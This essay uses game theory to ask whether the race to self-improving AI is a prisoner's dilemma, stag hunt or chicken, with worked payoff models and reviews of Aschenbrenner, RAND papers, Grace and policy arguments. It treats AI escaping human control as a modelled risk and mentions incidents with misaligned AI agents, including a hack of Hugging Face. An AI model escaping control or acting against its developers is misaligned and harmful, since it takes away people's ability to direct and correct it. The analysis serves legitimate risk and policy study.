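# Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or chicken: which game describes the race to self-improving AI?

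## The choice, the payoffs and the games

In recursive self-improvement, AI does the research that makes the next AI more capable, and that AI then does the same for its successor. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, may be close to starting this process. Each company, and each government behind it, has to choose between pushing on and holding back, and the result of either choice depends partly on what the rivals choose. Game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies such choices, has several standard games that the race might resemble, including the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken. People who write about AI disagree over which one fits. The answer matters in practice because two rivals who trust each other can keep up a pause without enforcement in a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each has a reason to break the pause as soon as it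 starts.

### Why self-improvement might settle the contest

In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" once a machine could design machines better than itself. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) recalled the prediction while reporting that AI laboratories were close to automating their research cycle. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the end point as a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human help. "We are not there yet," the company wrote, though it thought such a system could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a newsletter article about Anthropic's data, Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview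 release of Claude Code, its programming tool. Writing code is only part of research, though, and somebody still has to decide which experiments are worth running.

Reaching self-improving AI first could matter a great deal because self-improvement can turn a modest lead in time into a large lead in capability. In an invented example, two laboratories each double the capability of their systems every three months, and one is six months ahead, so its system is four times as capable as the other's. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead makes the leader's system 64 times as capable, and the leader also reaches the faster pace first. A lead that once looked like an ordinary commercial advantage might then let the leader dominate its rival or stop it from ever finishing.

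Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded from this in 2024 that being months behind "could mean being permanently left behind", and that the temptation to break out of any arms-control deal would be too strong for the deal to last. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, which a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, quotes the passage to argue against it. Katzke and Futerman (2025) also disagree with Aschenbrenner, even though they grant the premise that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give its owner a decisive military advantage. They conclude that states should still prefer to cooperate, because the race itself threatens war and loss of control. Loss of control means that self-improving AI escapes human direction, which would be a disaster for every player, including its maker. So even if the first across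 the threshold wins everything, which game the rivals are in depends on how winning compares with the other outcomes.

### Two choices and four payoffs

Here, racing means continuing past the self-improvement threshold and pausing means stopping short of it, which still allows a great deal of other AI work. Real developers have choices in between, and rivals may disagree about where the threshold is. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, the political scientist Kenneth Oye (1985) gave the example of détente, the easing of Cold War tension in the 1970s, when Washington and Moscow had markedly different views of what counted as breaking its terms. Two choices are still enough to show the incentives.

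Two players with two choices each can produce four outcomes. Each outcome has a letter that stands for its value to one player.

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The player pauses | R | S |
| The player races | T | P |

The letters come from the literature on the prisoner's dilemma. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) explains, T is the temptation to act alone, R the reward for mutual restraint, P the punishment when nobody holds back, and S the "sucker" payoff for holding back alone. A payoff covers everything the player cares about, so if a government cares about the survival of foreigners, its payoffs already include that. Only each player's ranking of its own four outcomes matters, so nobody needs to compare one player's payoffs with the other's.

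Officials were reasoning this way long before the theory existed. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) reproduced a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If Britain built alone, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost (T). If Russia built alone, Britain would be much worse off (S). If both built, the advantages would cancel and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no net gain (P). The memorandum recommended building. Jervis observed that it left out the possibility that neither side would build (R). Without that outcome, we can't tell whether the two empires would have gained anything by agreeing not to build.

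A dominant choice is a player's best choice whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. If both players have a dominant choice, those two choices form an equilibrium, but a game can also have one or more equilibria when neither player has a dominant choice.

All of this treats the race as a game played once. Rivals who expect to meet again can reward restraint and punish cheating. But Oye points out that repetition helps only if one round leaves the payoffs of the next roughly unchanged, and he gives surprise attack, in conditions that favour the attacker, as an exception. Crossing the self-improvement threshold looks like another exception if it settles the contest, because the laggard would have no later round in which to retaliate.

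### Two comparisons that sort the games

Suppose both players prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, so R is greater than P. Which game they are playing then depends on whether a player does better by racing or pausing when the rival pauses (T compared with R) and when the rival races (P compared with S).

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, uses the usual names for the two gaps, calling T minus R "greed" and P minus S "fear". These names can mislead if they are read as descriptions of feelings. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organizations, uses them only for differences between payoffs. A laboratory that wants to win because it trusts itself to build AI more safely than its competitors has positive greed in this sense, just as a would-be dictator does.

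The two comparisons determine a player's best reply to each of the rival's choices, and the best replies determine the equilibria. Ranking all four payoffs requires further conditions. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* lists the usual ones: each player prefers that the rival pause, whatever the player itself does (R above S, and T above P), and a player who races while the other pauses does better than the other (T above S). The table gives the resulting rankings for players with the same preferences. Its last row shows the game that results when R is not above P.

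| Game | Ranking | Best reply if the rival pauses | Best reply if the rival races | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Pause | Race | Both pause, or both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Pause | One races and the other pauses |
| Harmony | R > T > S > P | Pause | Pause | Both pause |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race | Race | Both race |

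In the prisoner's dilemma, greed and fear both give a player reason to race. Racing is the best choice whatever the rival does, so both players race and get P when they could have had R. In the stag hunt, only fear gives a player reason to race. Each player wants to do what the rival does, so the choice depends on what they expect the rival to do, and two players who would both prefer a joint pause can still end up racing. Theorists also call this game an assurance game, and Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma.

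Chicken has the greed but not the fear. Each player wants to race only if the other gives way, because a mutual race is the worst outcome. There are two equilibria of the kind in the table, one for each possible winner, and each player prefers the one it wins. Clifton mentions another equilibrium in which both players choose at random, so they sometimes both race.

Harmony has neither. Pausing is best whatever the rival does, and nobody needs a treaty. (Oye states the condition for harmony differently, as S above T, but his explanation is that the cooperative choice is best irrespective of what others do. That is the sense used here, and it allows T to stay above S.)

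A player who always prefers that the rival pause faces a deadlock if they also prefer mutual racing to a mutual pause. Their payoffs then rank T > P > R > S, which makes racing dominant. An observer can't distinguish a deadlock from a prisoner's dilemma by watching the players, because everybody races in both. However, players in a deadlock would refuse an enforceable agreement to stop, which players in a prisoner's dilemma would gladly sign.

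A stag hunt between suspicious players also produces a mutual race, so conduct alone is poor evidence of which game they are playing. Oye reports that the political scientist Harrison Wagner thought his colleagues were too quick to apply the three famous games. Wagner advised them to consider first that states in conflict may have no common interest to realize, and to consider that states that cooperate may never have been tempted to do otherwise.

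### Where the games come from

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, devised an experiment to test whether people who play a game of this type settle on its Nash equilibrium. They had two colleagues play what we now call the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the players did not simply defect throughout. John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, objected that the result for a hundred rounds did not show what would be rational in a single round, and Flood printed his comments as a footnote.

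The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners a little later, to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other keeps silent, the one who confessed goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole, and if both keep silent, they receive token sentences on a lesser charge. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both do worse than if they had kept silent. Writers usually credit Tucker with the name too, but it does not appear in the handout from his talk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it was first printed in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

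The stag hunt is much older. In his eighteenth-century discourse on the origins of inequality, Jean-Jacques Rousseau imagined hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who leaves to chase a passing hare will eat, though less well than if they had caught the stag, and the others will go hungry. Rousseau told the story to show how people might first have come to cooperate to meet a passing need. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, used it in 1959 to argue nearly the opposite, that states with a common interest will often fail to secure it.

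Jervis turned the parable into a ranking of outcomes for armed states. They most prefer general disarmament, then being armed while the others are not, then an arms race with a high risk of war, and least of all being disarmed among armed neighbours. Jervis gave several reasons why anyone would defect even though everyone has the same first choice. A hunter may doubt that the others understand the situation or can control themselves when the hare appears, or he may suspect that some third hunter is unreliable. Voicing the doubt makes matters worse, because it gives the others grounds to doubt him. Players in the stag hunt have only defensive incentives to defect, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma, as Jervis put it, they have "offensive as well as defensive incentives to defect".

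In *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell likened the brinkmanship of the nuclear powers to chicken, a sport of "youthful degenerates" who drive two fast cars at each other along a white line to see who will swerve first. Each driver most wants to hold the line while the other swerves. If both swerve, their reputations suffer a little. Swerving alone is humiliating, but a crash is worse. In Clifton's sample payoffs, a driver who holds on while the other swerves gets 1, the one who swerves gets −1, and each gets −10 in a crash. The economist Thomas Schelling made this sort of competition in taking risks central to his account of nuclear crises in *Arms and Influence* (1966). In a 1971 article, Glenn Snyder compared chicken with the prisoner's dilemma as models of international politics.

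Harmony and deadlock have no famous story because they contain no puzzle. Oye's example of harmony is a world of countries so convinced of free trade that each would keep its ports open even if all the others closed theirs. For deadlock, he imagines a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer an arms race to arms control.

### A model in which the risks decide the game

Jervis noticed that changing the payoffs can turn one game into another. For example, a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if the gains from mutual cooperation grow relative to the gains from exploiting the other side. The same thing happens in AI when people change their minds about the danger, and a small model can show how.

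The model adapts the one in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. W is the value of winning the race with an AI that stays under control. L is the value of losing to a rival who keeps its own AI under control. D is the value, the same for both players, of a disaster in which the winning AI escapes control. The model measures all three relative to a mutual pause, which has a value of zero. The chance of disaster is p1 if only one side races and p2 if both do. These values and probabilities give the four payoffs.

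- T = (1 − p1)W + p1·D
- S = (1 − p1)L + p1·D
- P = (1 − p2)(W + L)/2 + p2·D
- R = 0

A player who races alone wins unless its AI escapes, which gives T. A player who pauses while the rival races loses unless the rival's AI escapes, which gives S. The term p1·D appears in both because pausing doesn't protect a player from an accident in the rival's laboratory. When both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the expected prize, before counting the risk of disaster, is the average of W and L. Because these payoffs are expected values, with each outcome weighted by its probability, the sizes of W, L and D now matter as well as their order. For example, it matters whether disaster is twice or fifty times as bad as winning is good.

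If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −9, the formulas become T = 1 − 10·p1, S = −1 − 8·p1 and P = −9·p2. The table below keeps the values of winning, losing and disaster fixed and varies only the two risks, p1 and p2.

| p1 (one side races) | p2 (both race) | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 20% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Stag hunt |
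| 5% | 25% | 0.50 | 0 | −2.25 | −1.40 | Chicken |
| 20% | 40% | −1.00 | 0 | −3.60 | −2.60 | Harmony |

All the inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how bad disaster would be compared with how good victory would be, and the percentages were chosen only to produce four different games.

In the first row, racing alone brings a 95 percent chance of 1 and a 5 percent chance of −9, for an expected payoff of 0.95 − 0.45, or 0.50. That beats the zero from a mutual pause, so greed gives a player a reason to race. If the rival races, joining in yields −0.45 and staying out yields −1.40, so fear is a reason to race as well. If both risks rise to 20 percent, the greed motive disappears, because the expected loss from disaster exceeds the expected gain from winning (with these payoffs, the switch comes at 10 percent). The fear motive remains, because a player who stays out while the rival races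 bears the same danger and gives up any chance of winning.

This holds generally. When the two risks both equal p, P exceeds S by (1 − p)(W − L)/2. Unless disaster is certain, that is positive for anyone who would rather win than lose, however bad D is. The LessWrong post uses a single risk for both situations and sets losing as far below zero as winning is above it, so as the danger rises its model moves from the prisoner's dilemma to the stag hunt and stays there. Chicken and harmony become possible only when a second racer adds enough danger, as in the last two rows of the table.

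Whether a second racer adds danger depends on the nature of AI and on how people behave under pressure. The post assumes that the first superintelligence defeats or prevents every later one, so only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In the discussion below it, the author concedes that if a loser's AI could also cause one, the game would be harmony across the whole upper end of the range of risk. A rough calculation with the model supports this. Suppose that each racing system has the same independent chance of escaping, and that one escape is enough for a disaster. If each chance is 20 percent, the combined risk is 36 percent, and with p1 at 20 percent the game is already harmony. If each chance is 5 percent, the combined risk is a little under 10 percent, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Haste could also raise p2, if competitors skip safety work that a lone developer would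 have done.

A mutual pause scores zero even for somebody who thinks it gives up a great deal, such as the cures they expect from advanced AI. In this model that belief shows up as a higher W and a less negative L, since even the loser of the race gets the medicines. These changes can make the game a deadlock. Suppose winning stays at 1 and disaster at −9, but losing is only −0.5 and both risks are 2 percent. Then T is 0.80, P is 0.065 and S is −0.67. Mutual racing is now slightly better than the mutual pause, and neither player would want an agreement to stop even if somebody could guarantee it. The margin is thin because disaster is so heavily weighted. Once the shared risk goes above about 2.7 percent, P drops below zero and the players are back in a prisoner's dilemma.

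## The case that it is a prisoner's dilemma

The most common argument against a pause is that if we stop and they don't, they win everything. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a 2026 essay by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, disputes this argument and calls it a mantra in Silicon Valley and among policymakers in Washington and Beijing.

Taken literally, the sentence is only about S, the payoff for pausing while the rival races. That explains fear, which players in a stag hunt also have. A prisoner's dilemma also requires greed, meaning that T is higher than R, so a player wants to race even if the rival really has stopped. Many people who use the argument defend the claim about S and take the claim about T for granted, but Leopold Aschenbrenner defended both.

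### Why a treaty might not hold

Aschenbrenner made his case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He begins with how much the winner would gain. In the Gulf War, an American-led coalition had a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology over Iraq, which had the fourth-largest army in the world. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in that time. If the intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of months might be enough. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, since better sensors could find submarines, and swarms of tiny drones could disable missiles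 before launch.

He describes losing in equally extreme terms. A dictator with superintelligence could impose his will on other countries and police his own population with robots that never disobey, so neither a coup nor a revolt could remove him. In the running model, W is large and L is far below zero.

This is a dilemma only if China has a chance of winning, and Aschenbrenner argued that it had a good one. China could already make chips with 7-nanometre technology, which he thought good enough, and in ten years it had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. It could also steal algorithms and finished models from American laboratories, which guarded them poorly. If it then took fewer precautions than the Americans, it might even reach superintelligence before them.

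Aschenbrenner calls it "fanciful" to hope that both governments will become frightened enough to sign a treaty, and he has a good reason. A government that believes AI could become powerful enough to threaten everyone will probably also believe that it could make one country supreme. This doesn't settle which belief would weigh more with leaders, and Aschenbrenner concludes too quickly that the prospect of supremacy would.

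Any treaty would then face the risk of what he calls "breakout", in which a party secretly or suddenly restarts its programme. In his account, each party would be tempted to restart and would fear that the others were about to do the same. These are the greed and fear of the prisoner's dilemma, and his argument depends on both. If no party wanted to break out of a treaty the others were keeping, each party's fear would rest on a mistake about the others, which inspectors could correct.

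Aschenbrenner explains in a footnote why he expects an AI treaty to be less stable than the nuclear agreements of the 1980s. Those agreements left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. Cheating by building more would have gained either side little, because the other could still have destroyed it. A treaty that cut both arsenals to zero would have been much more fragile, since the first country to rebuild a few bombs would have held a monopoly. Aschenbrenner thinks a halt to AI development resembles a treaty that bans all nuclear weapons, because if a few months' lead is decisive, a secret crash programme could bring total victory.

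He doesn't welcome the race. He expects both sides to abandon caution if it is close, and he thinks that even a narrow American win would probably be a "pyrrhic victory". He calls a safety treaty unrealistic rather than undesirable, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma and not a deadlock. He proposes that the democracies get about two years ahead, so that they can use, say, six months of that lead to work on safety in the middle of the intelligence explosion. Once China could see that it was going to lose, they would offer it a deal that included a promise not to interfere in its affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits.

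### Calls for a ban and the reply about China

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, released a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The statement, reprinted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

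Five days later James Pethokoukis replied for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank in Washington, that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to ..." (quoted in *The Selfish Moratorium*). The signatories had asked for a prohibition without limiting it to any country. A ban that China also observed would give China no such advantage, so Pethokoukis must be assuming that China would ignore it or cheat. He may well be right, but then he is comparing a race with a one-sided pause. The signatories could agree that a one-sided pause would give China an advantage and still want a ban that binds everyone.

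His position has not softened. In *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026), he asked readers to imagine that a Chinese company had been the one to unveil a powerful AI in late 2022. In *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (September 2026), he attributed calls for a permanent ban to an aversion to the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism.

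The assumption about China is easier to defend when the proposal is an American law. When Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, objected that China would not stop just because the United States had. Its president, Daniel Castro, wrote in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026) that the law would give Beijing a strategic advantage while "doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". Leavy sided with Donald Trump, who had been posting about the need to win the AI race, in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), published the same month.

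AEI's writers do not all agree. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argues that the US should slow down, provided that Washington gets serious about securing matching restraint from China. A player in a stag hunt would set that condition, but so would a player in a prisoner's dilemma if somebody could enforce the deal. The condition alone therefore doesn't show which game its supporters think they are in.

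People apply the same reasoning to companies. After the heads of competing AI firms called for restraint in September 2026, Martin warned in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could still make a slowdown unlikely.

### RAND's one-shot model

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) turned the argument into a small model for RAND. Two countries compete to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. Exactly one country will develop AGI. That country gets A, the first-mover payoff, and the other gets B, the payoff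 from adopting the technology later.

If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country still wins with probability x, which is less than one half. When either country accelerates, both suffer a shared harm c from the added danger, which includes loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.

In this model somebody always builds AGI, so the cautious option is slower, safer development rather than a full pause. The four letters still apply if R is the payoff when both countries keep to the baseline. The table gives one country's expected payoffs, first as formulas and then for A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. These values are illustrative, because Abraham and colleagues use only symbols.

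| Payoff | Formula | c = 10 | c = 16 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (accelerate alone) | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 66 | 60 | 51 |
| R (both at baseline) | (A + B)/2 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| P (both accelerate) | (A + B)/2 − c | 50 | 44 | 35 |
| S (baseline alone) | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 34 | 28 | 19 |
| Game | | Prisoner's dilemma | Dividing line | Stag hunt |

Suppose the rival keeps to the baseline. By accelerating, a country raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain of 0.5 − x. Winning instead of losing is worth A − B, so the extra speed is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The country also brings the cost c on itself, which it would otherwise have avoided. This gives the first comparison:

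T − R = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

Now suppose the rival accelerates. By accelerating too, the country raises its chance from x to 0.5, which is the same gain as before. But it pays c whatever it does, so c drops out of the second comparison:

P − S = (0.5 − x)(A − B)

The second expression is always positive, because x is below one half and winning beats losing. Each country therefore wants to accelerate if it expects the other to. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, each also wants to accelerate against a cautious rival, so accelerating is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, both staying at the baseline is an equilibrium, and so is both accelerating. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and its payoffs rank as in a stag hunt. In the example, the extra speed is worth 0.2 × 80, or 16, so the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt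 when c rises above 16.

The paper's title mentions only the prisoner's dilemma, but Abraham and colleagues present the two results side by side as "World 1" and "World 2". RAND's newsletter covered the work in *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) under the headline "Competition or Cooperation?" Citing the paper as proof that the race is a prisoner's dilemma leaves out half its findings. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China are stuck in a prisoner's dilemma if both governments judge that the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, but that their incentives can favour cooperation if both come to judge the opposite.

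Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention of the 1970s as an example of rivals who restrained themselves because they recognized a common danger. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and kept developing biological weapons in secret. This cheating is better evidence for a prisoner's dilemma than most of what people say about China, because it suggests that a government may keep building a weapon after its rival has given it up. It would be weaker evidence if Soviet leaders believed the Americans were cheating too, because fear alone could then explain the Soviet program.

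### How much danger would change the game?

The main weakness of the case, as RAND's condition shows, is that it works only if c is small or governments discount it. The Leuven researchers make the same objection. The argument for racing, they write, rests on a hidden assumption that losing control of superintelligence would do less harm than the expected benefit of supremacy. They accept that this holds for many weapons. A missile mainly harms the enemy, and its builder has to worry only about how the enemy will respond. The Manhattan Project scientists, likewise, were building a bomb that would devastate its target and spare its makers. But an AI that escapes control threatens its developer as much as anybody else.

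In this model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if c is small. Since x can't be less than zero, the extra speed is never worth more than half the gap between A and B. With A at 100 and B at 20, any shared cost above 40 rules out a prisoner's dilemma, even if the cautious country has almost no chance of winning. If c is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the harm it would do, even a small probability can push c past the limit. For example, if the harm is 1,000, ten times the value of being first, a probability of 1.6 percent makes c equal to 16, which is the limit when x is 0.3. Any higher probability turns the game into a stag hunt.

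Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, so even the loser gains something from AGI. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view of defeat would object that the loser might be far worse off than before if a dictatorship won. The paper's algebra also works with a negative B. If losing is worth −100 and a cautious country has almost no chance against a racing one, the extra speed is worth nearly 100, and the limit rises from 1.6 percent to almost 10 percent. (The running model has the same proportions and also switches at 10 percent.) The prisoner's dilemma is therefore most plausible to people who think losing would itself be a catastrophe.

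The value of x matters just as much. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the United States could run its AI research below full speed without losing its lead. He puts its research lead at only a few months, but it has about nine times China's computing power for AI, a lead of several years. If he is right, x could be close to one half for the United States, because holding back would hardly reduce its chance of winning. At x = 0.45, with A and B at their original values, the extra speed is worth only 4. However, Parrack is describing slower research while companies continue to sell AI. A complete halt would give China more time to catch up.

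Defenders of racing reply that a rival's victory is a near and concrete danger, whereas the disaster is speculative. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) says that proposals for a ban "rest on speculation, not evidence", and Castro wrote in 2026 that many of the most dire risks "remain speculative". The reply has some force. Countries have often used a military advantage against their neighbours, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence escape, and a government has good reason to give more weight to familiar dangers.

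This argument has less force than it seems, though. A speculative risk is one that nobody can measure well, and it could still be larger than 1.6 percent, or even 10 percent. The disaster also isn't obviously further away than the victory. Abraham and colleagues assume that the harm comes when AGI arrives, which is also when the winner starts to collect the prize, so a government that cares mainly about the next few years has no reason to count one and ignore the other.

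Total victory is also speculative. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slight edge in the best AI models would become military domination, and why factories, energy, alliances and logistics would no longer matter. If superintelligence were powerful enough to make all of these irrelevant, its owner couldn't be sure of controlling it.

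Events have also made the reply harder to defend. In 2025 ITIF described AI systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". In October 2026 Parrack wrote about a series of incidents with misaligned AI agents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and about the industry leaders who responded by calling for a slower pace. These incidents were nothing like the disaster in the model, but they are evidence about loss of control that did not exist when ITIF first made its argument.

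Aschenbrenner doesn't use this reply, because he thinks the danger is real. He expects extreme safety risks during the intelligence explosion and argues that only a country with a comfortable lead could slow down to deal with them, so he sees getting ahead as the way to keep c low. But the argument depends on having that lead. If the American advantage in research is a few months, as Parrack estimates, it is much closer to the two months that Aschenbrenner said would leave no margin for safety than to the two years he hoped for.

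### Sabotage, wonder weapons and first strikes

A country that wants to win can also slow its rival down. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games in which each can sabotage the other. In the first game, a prisoner's dilemma played once, the two economies would grow fastest if the countries cooperated. But sabotage is the dominant choice, because each country does better by hindering the other whatever the other does. Both therefore do it, and both grow more slowly than if they had cooperated. A promise to stop racing would not be enough to end the sabotage, because each country would also need some assurance that the other was staying out of its data centres.

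Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage by rivals is meant to discourage any country from bidding for sole dominance. In Root's first game, by contrast, the countries do sabotage each other, and both end up poorer. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat of sabotage isn't credible, because neither country has the means to carry it out short of using nuclear weapons. If that is right, sabotage would gain a country much less than Root's result requires.

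Root then adds three complications, each of which strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. One is "wonder weapons", destabilizing arms that a breakthrough in AGI might make possible. Such a weapon would plausibly raise T for the country that gets it and lower S for the country that doesn't.

Repeated play is the standard remedy for a prisoner's dilemma, but as Oye noted, it works only if each round leaves the next round's payoffs roughly unchanged. A wonder weapon that one side acquired in an early round would change the payoffs in all later rounds. Abraham and colleagues do find conditions under which repetition supports cooperation in their own model.

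The last complication is the pre-emptive strike. According to Aschenbrenner's chapter, if both countries are racing towards superintelligence, the laggard will have a strong reason to disable the leader's computing clusters in the short period before the leader pulls away for good. The leader can foresee this and has a reason to strike first. Competition that began over growth rates could then end in an attack.

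Conditions for cooperation, in the form of support for nonproliferation, appear only when Root adds cumulative risk from misuse, misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous systems. In the running model, racing alone becomes worse than a mutual pause when the chance of disaster reaches 10 percent. Suppose that reaching superintelligence takes several steps, each with a 2 percent chance of disaster. The total chance is 9.6 percent after five steps and 11.4 percent after six. A government that considered only the 2 percent risk of the next step would keep going past that threshold.

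## The case that it is a stag hunt

People who think the race is a stag hunt accept that a government may do better to race if its rival refuses to stop. But they deny that it would want to race if its rival had stopped.

Some of the disagreement may be over words. Before writing *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Vaughn Papenhausen, a philosophy teacher, included the title in *Non-exhaustive list of posts I want to write at some point*. A reader replied that people who call the race a prisoner's dilemma are clearly wrong, but may only mean that what you should do depends on what others do. That is true of a stag hunt and of chicken, but not of a prisoner's dilemma.

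### From arms race to suicide race

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) turned an arms race into a stag hunt by changing its rules. Under the original rules, building weapons costs one unit, and a player who ends the round with more weapons than the other takes all of the other's property, worth 10 units. A player who builds alone therefore gains 9 units, and the other loses 10. If both build, each loses one unit and neither takes anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Grace remarks that it is always better to get out of the game.

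Grace then supposes that building destroys the world. In this "suicide race", if anybody builds, both players lose their ten units, and a builder also loses the unit it spent. A player who thinks a rival might build has no reason to build first, because the result would be the same except for the wasted unit. Grace considers this a closer model for anyone who believes that misaligned AI means near-certain death. But few people are that pessimistic, so in her "safety-or-suicide race" the world ends only with some probability, and if it survives, the players take each other's property as before. She calculates the payoffs for a 50 percent chance of doom, which puts each one halfway between its values in the other two games.

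| Payoff | Arms race (no chance of doom) | Safety-or-suicide race (50% chance) | Suicide race (certain doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (build alone) | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| R (neither builds) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P (both build) | −1 | −6 | −11 |
| S (only the rival builds) | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Harmony |

The payoff for building alone is −1, the cost of building, because taking ten units from the rival and losing ten in the disaster are equally likely and cancel out. At a 50 percent chance of disaster, the payoffs rank R > T > P > S, and Grace writes, "Now you want to do whatever the other player is doing." S is the same at any chance of disaster, because she treats conquest and extinction as equally bad, and a player who holds back while the rival builds is certain to suffer one or the other.

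Grace says that the game turns back into an arms race if doom is very unlikely and into a suicide race if it is very likely, but she doesn't work out where. Her rules give the answer. If p is the chance of doom when anybody builds, then:

- T = 9 − 20p
- R = 0
- P = −1 − 10p
- S = −10

T drops below R when p passes 45 percent, and P drops below S when it passes 90 percent. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma below 45 percent, a stag hunt between 45 and 90 percent, and harmony above 90 percent. It is the running model with W at 10, L and D both at −10, the same risk whether one side races or both do, and a cost of one unit for building. That cost produces the harmony region, because a player facing near-certain disaster does better to save its money.

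A threshold of 45 percent seems to defeat the case for a stag hunt, since hardly anyone who runs a government or a laboratory thinks the danger is that high. Grace herself reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. At those odds, with her numbers, the payoff for building alone is between 7 and 8, and the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

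But she also warns that all her numbers are made up, and that the loss from human extinction is not ten times the research cost of building powerful AI. Suppose the loss from extinction is 100 units instead of ten, while the prize stays at ten. The temptation to build alone then disappears once the chance of doom passes about 8 percent. The upper boundary stays at 90 percent, because a player whose rival builds faces the same risk of extinction whether or not it builds too, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its choice. The game is therefore a stag hunt at any risk between about 8 and 90 percent. For a 5 percent risk to remove the temptation, the loss from extinction would have to be more than 170 units, or 17 times the prize, and many people would say that it is.

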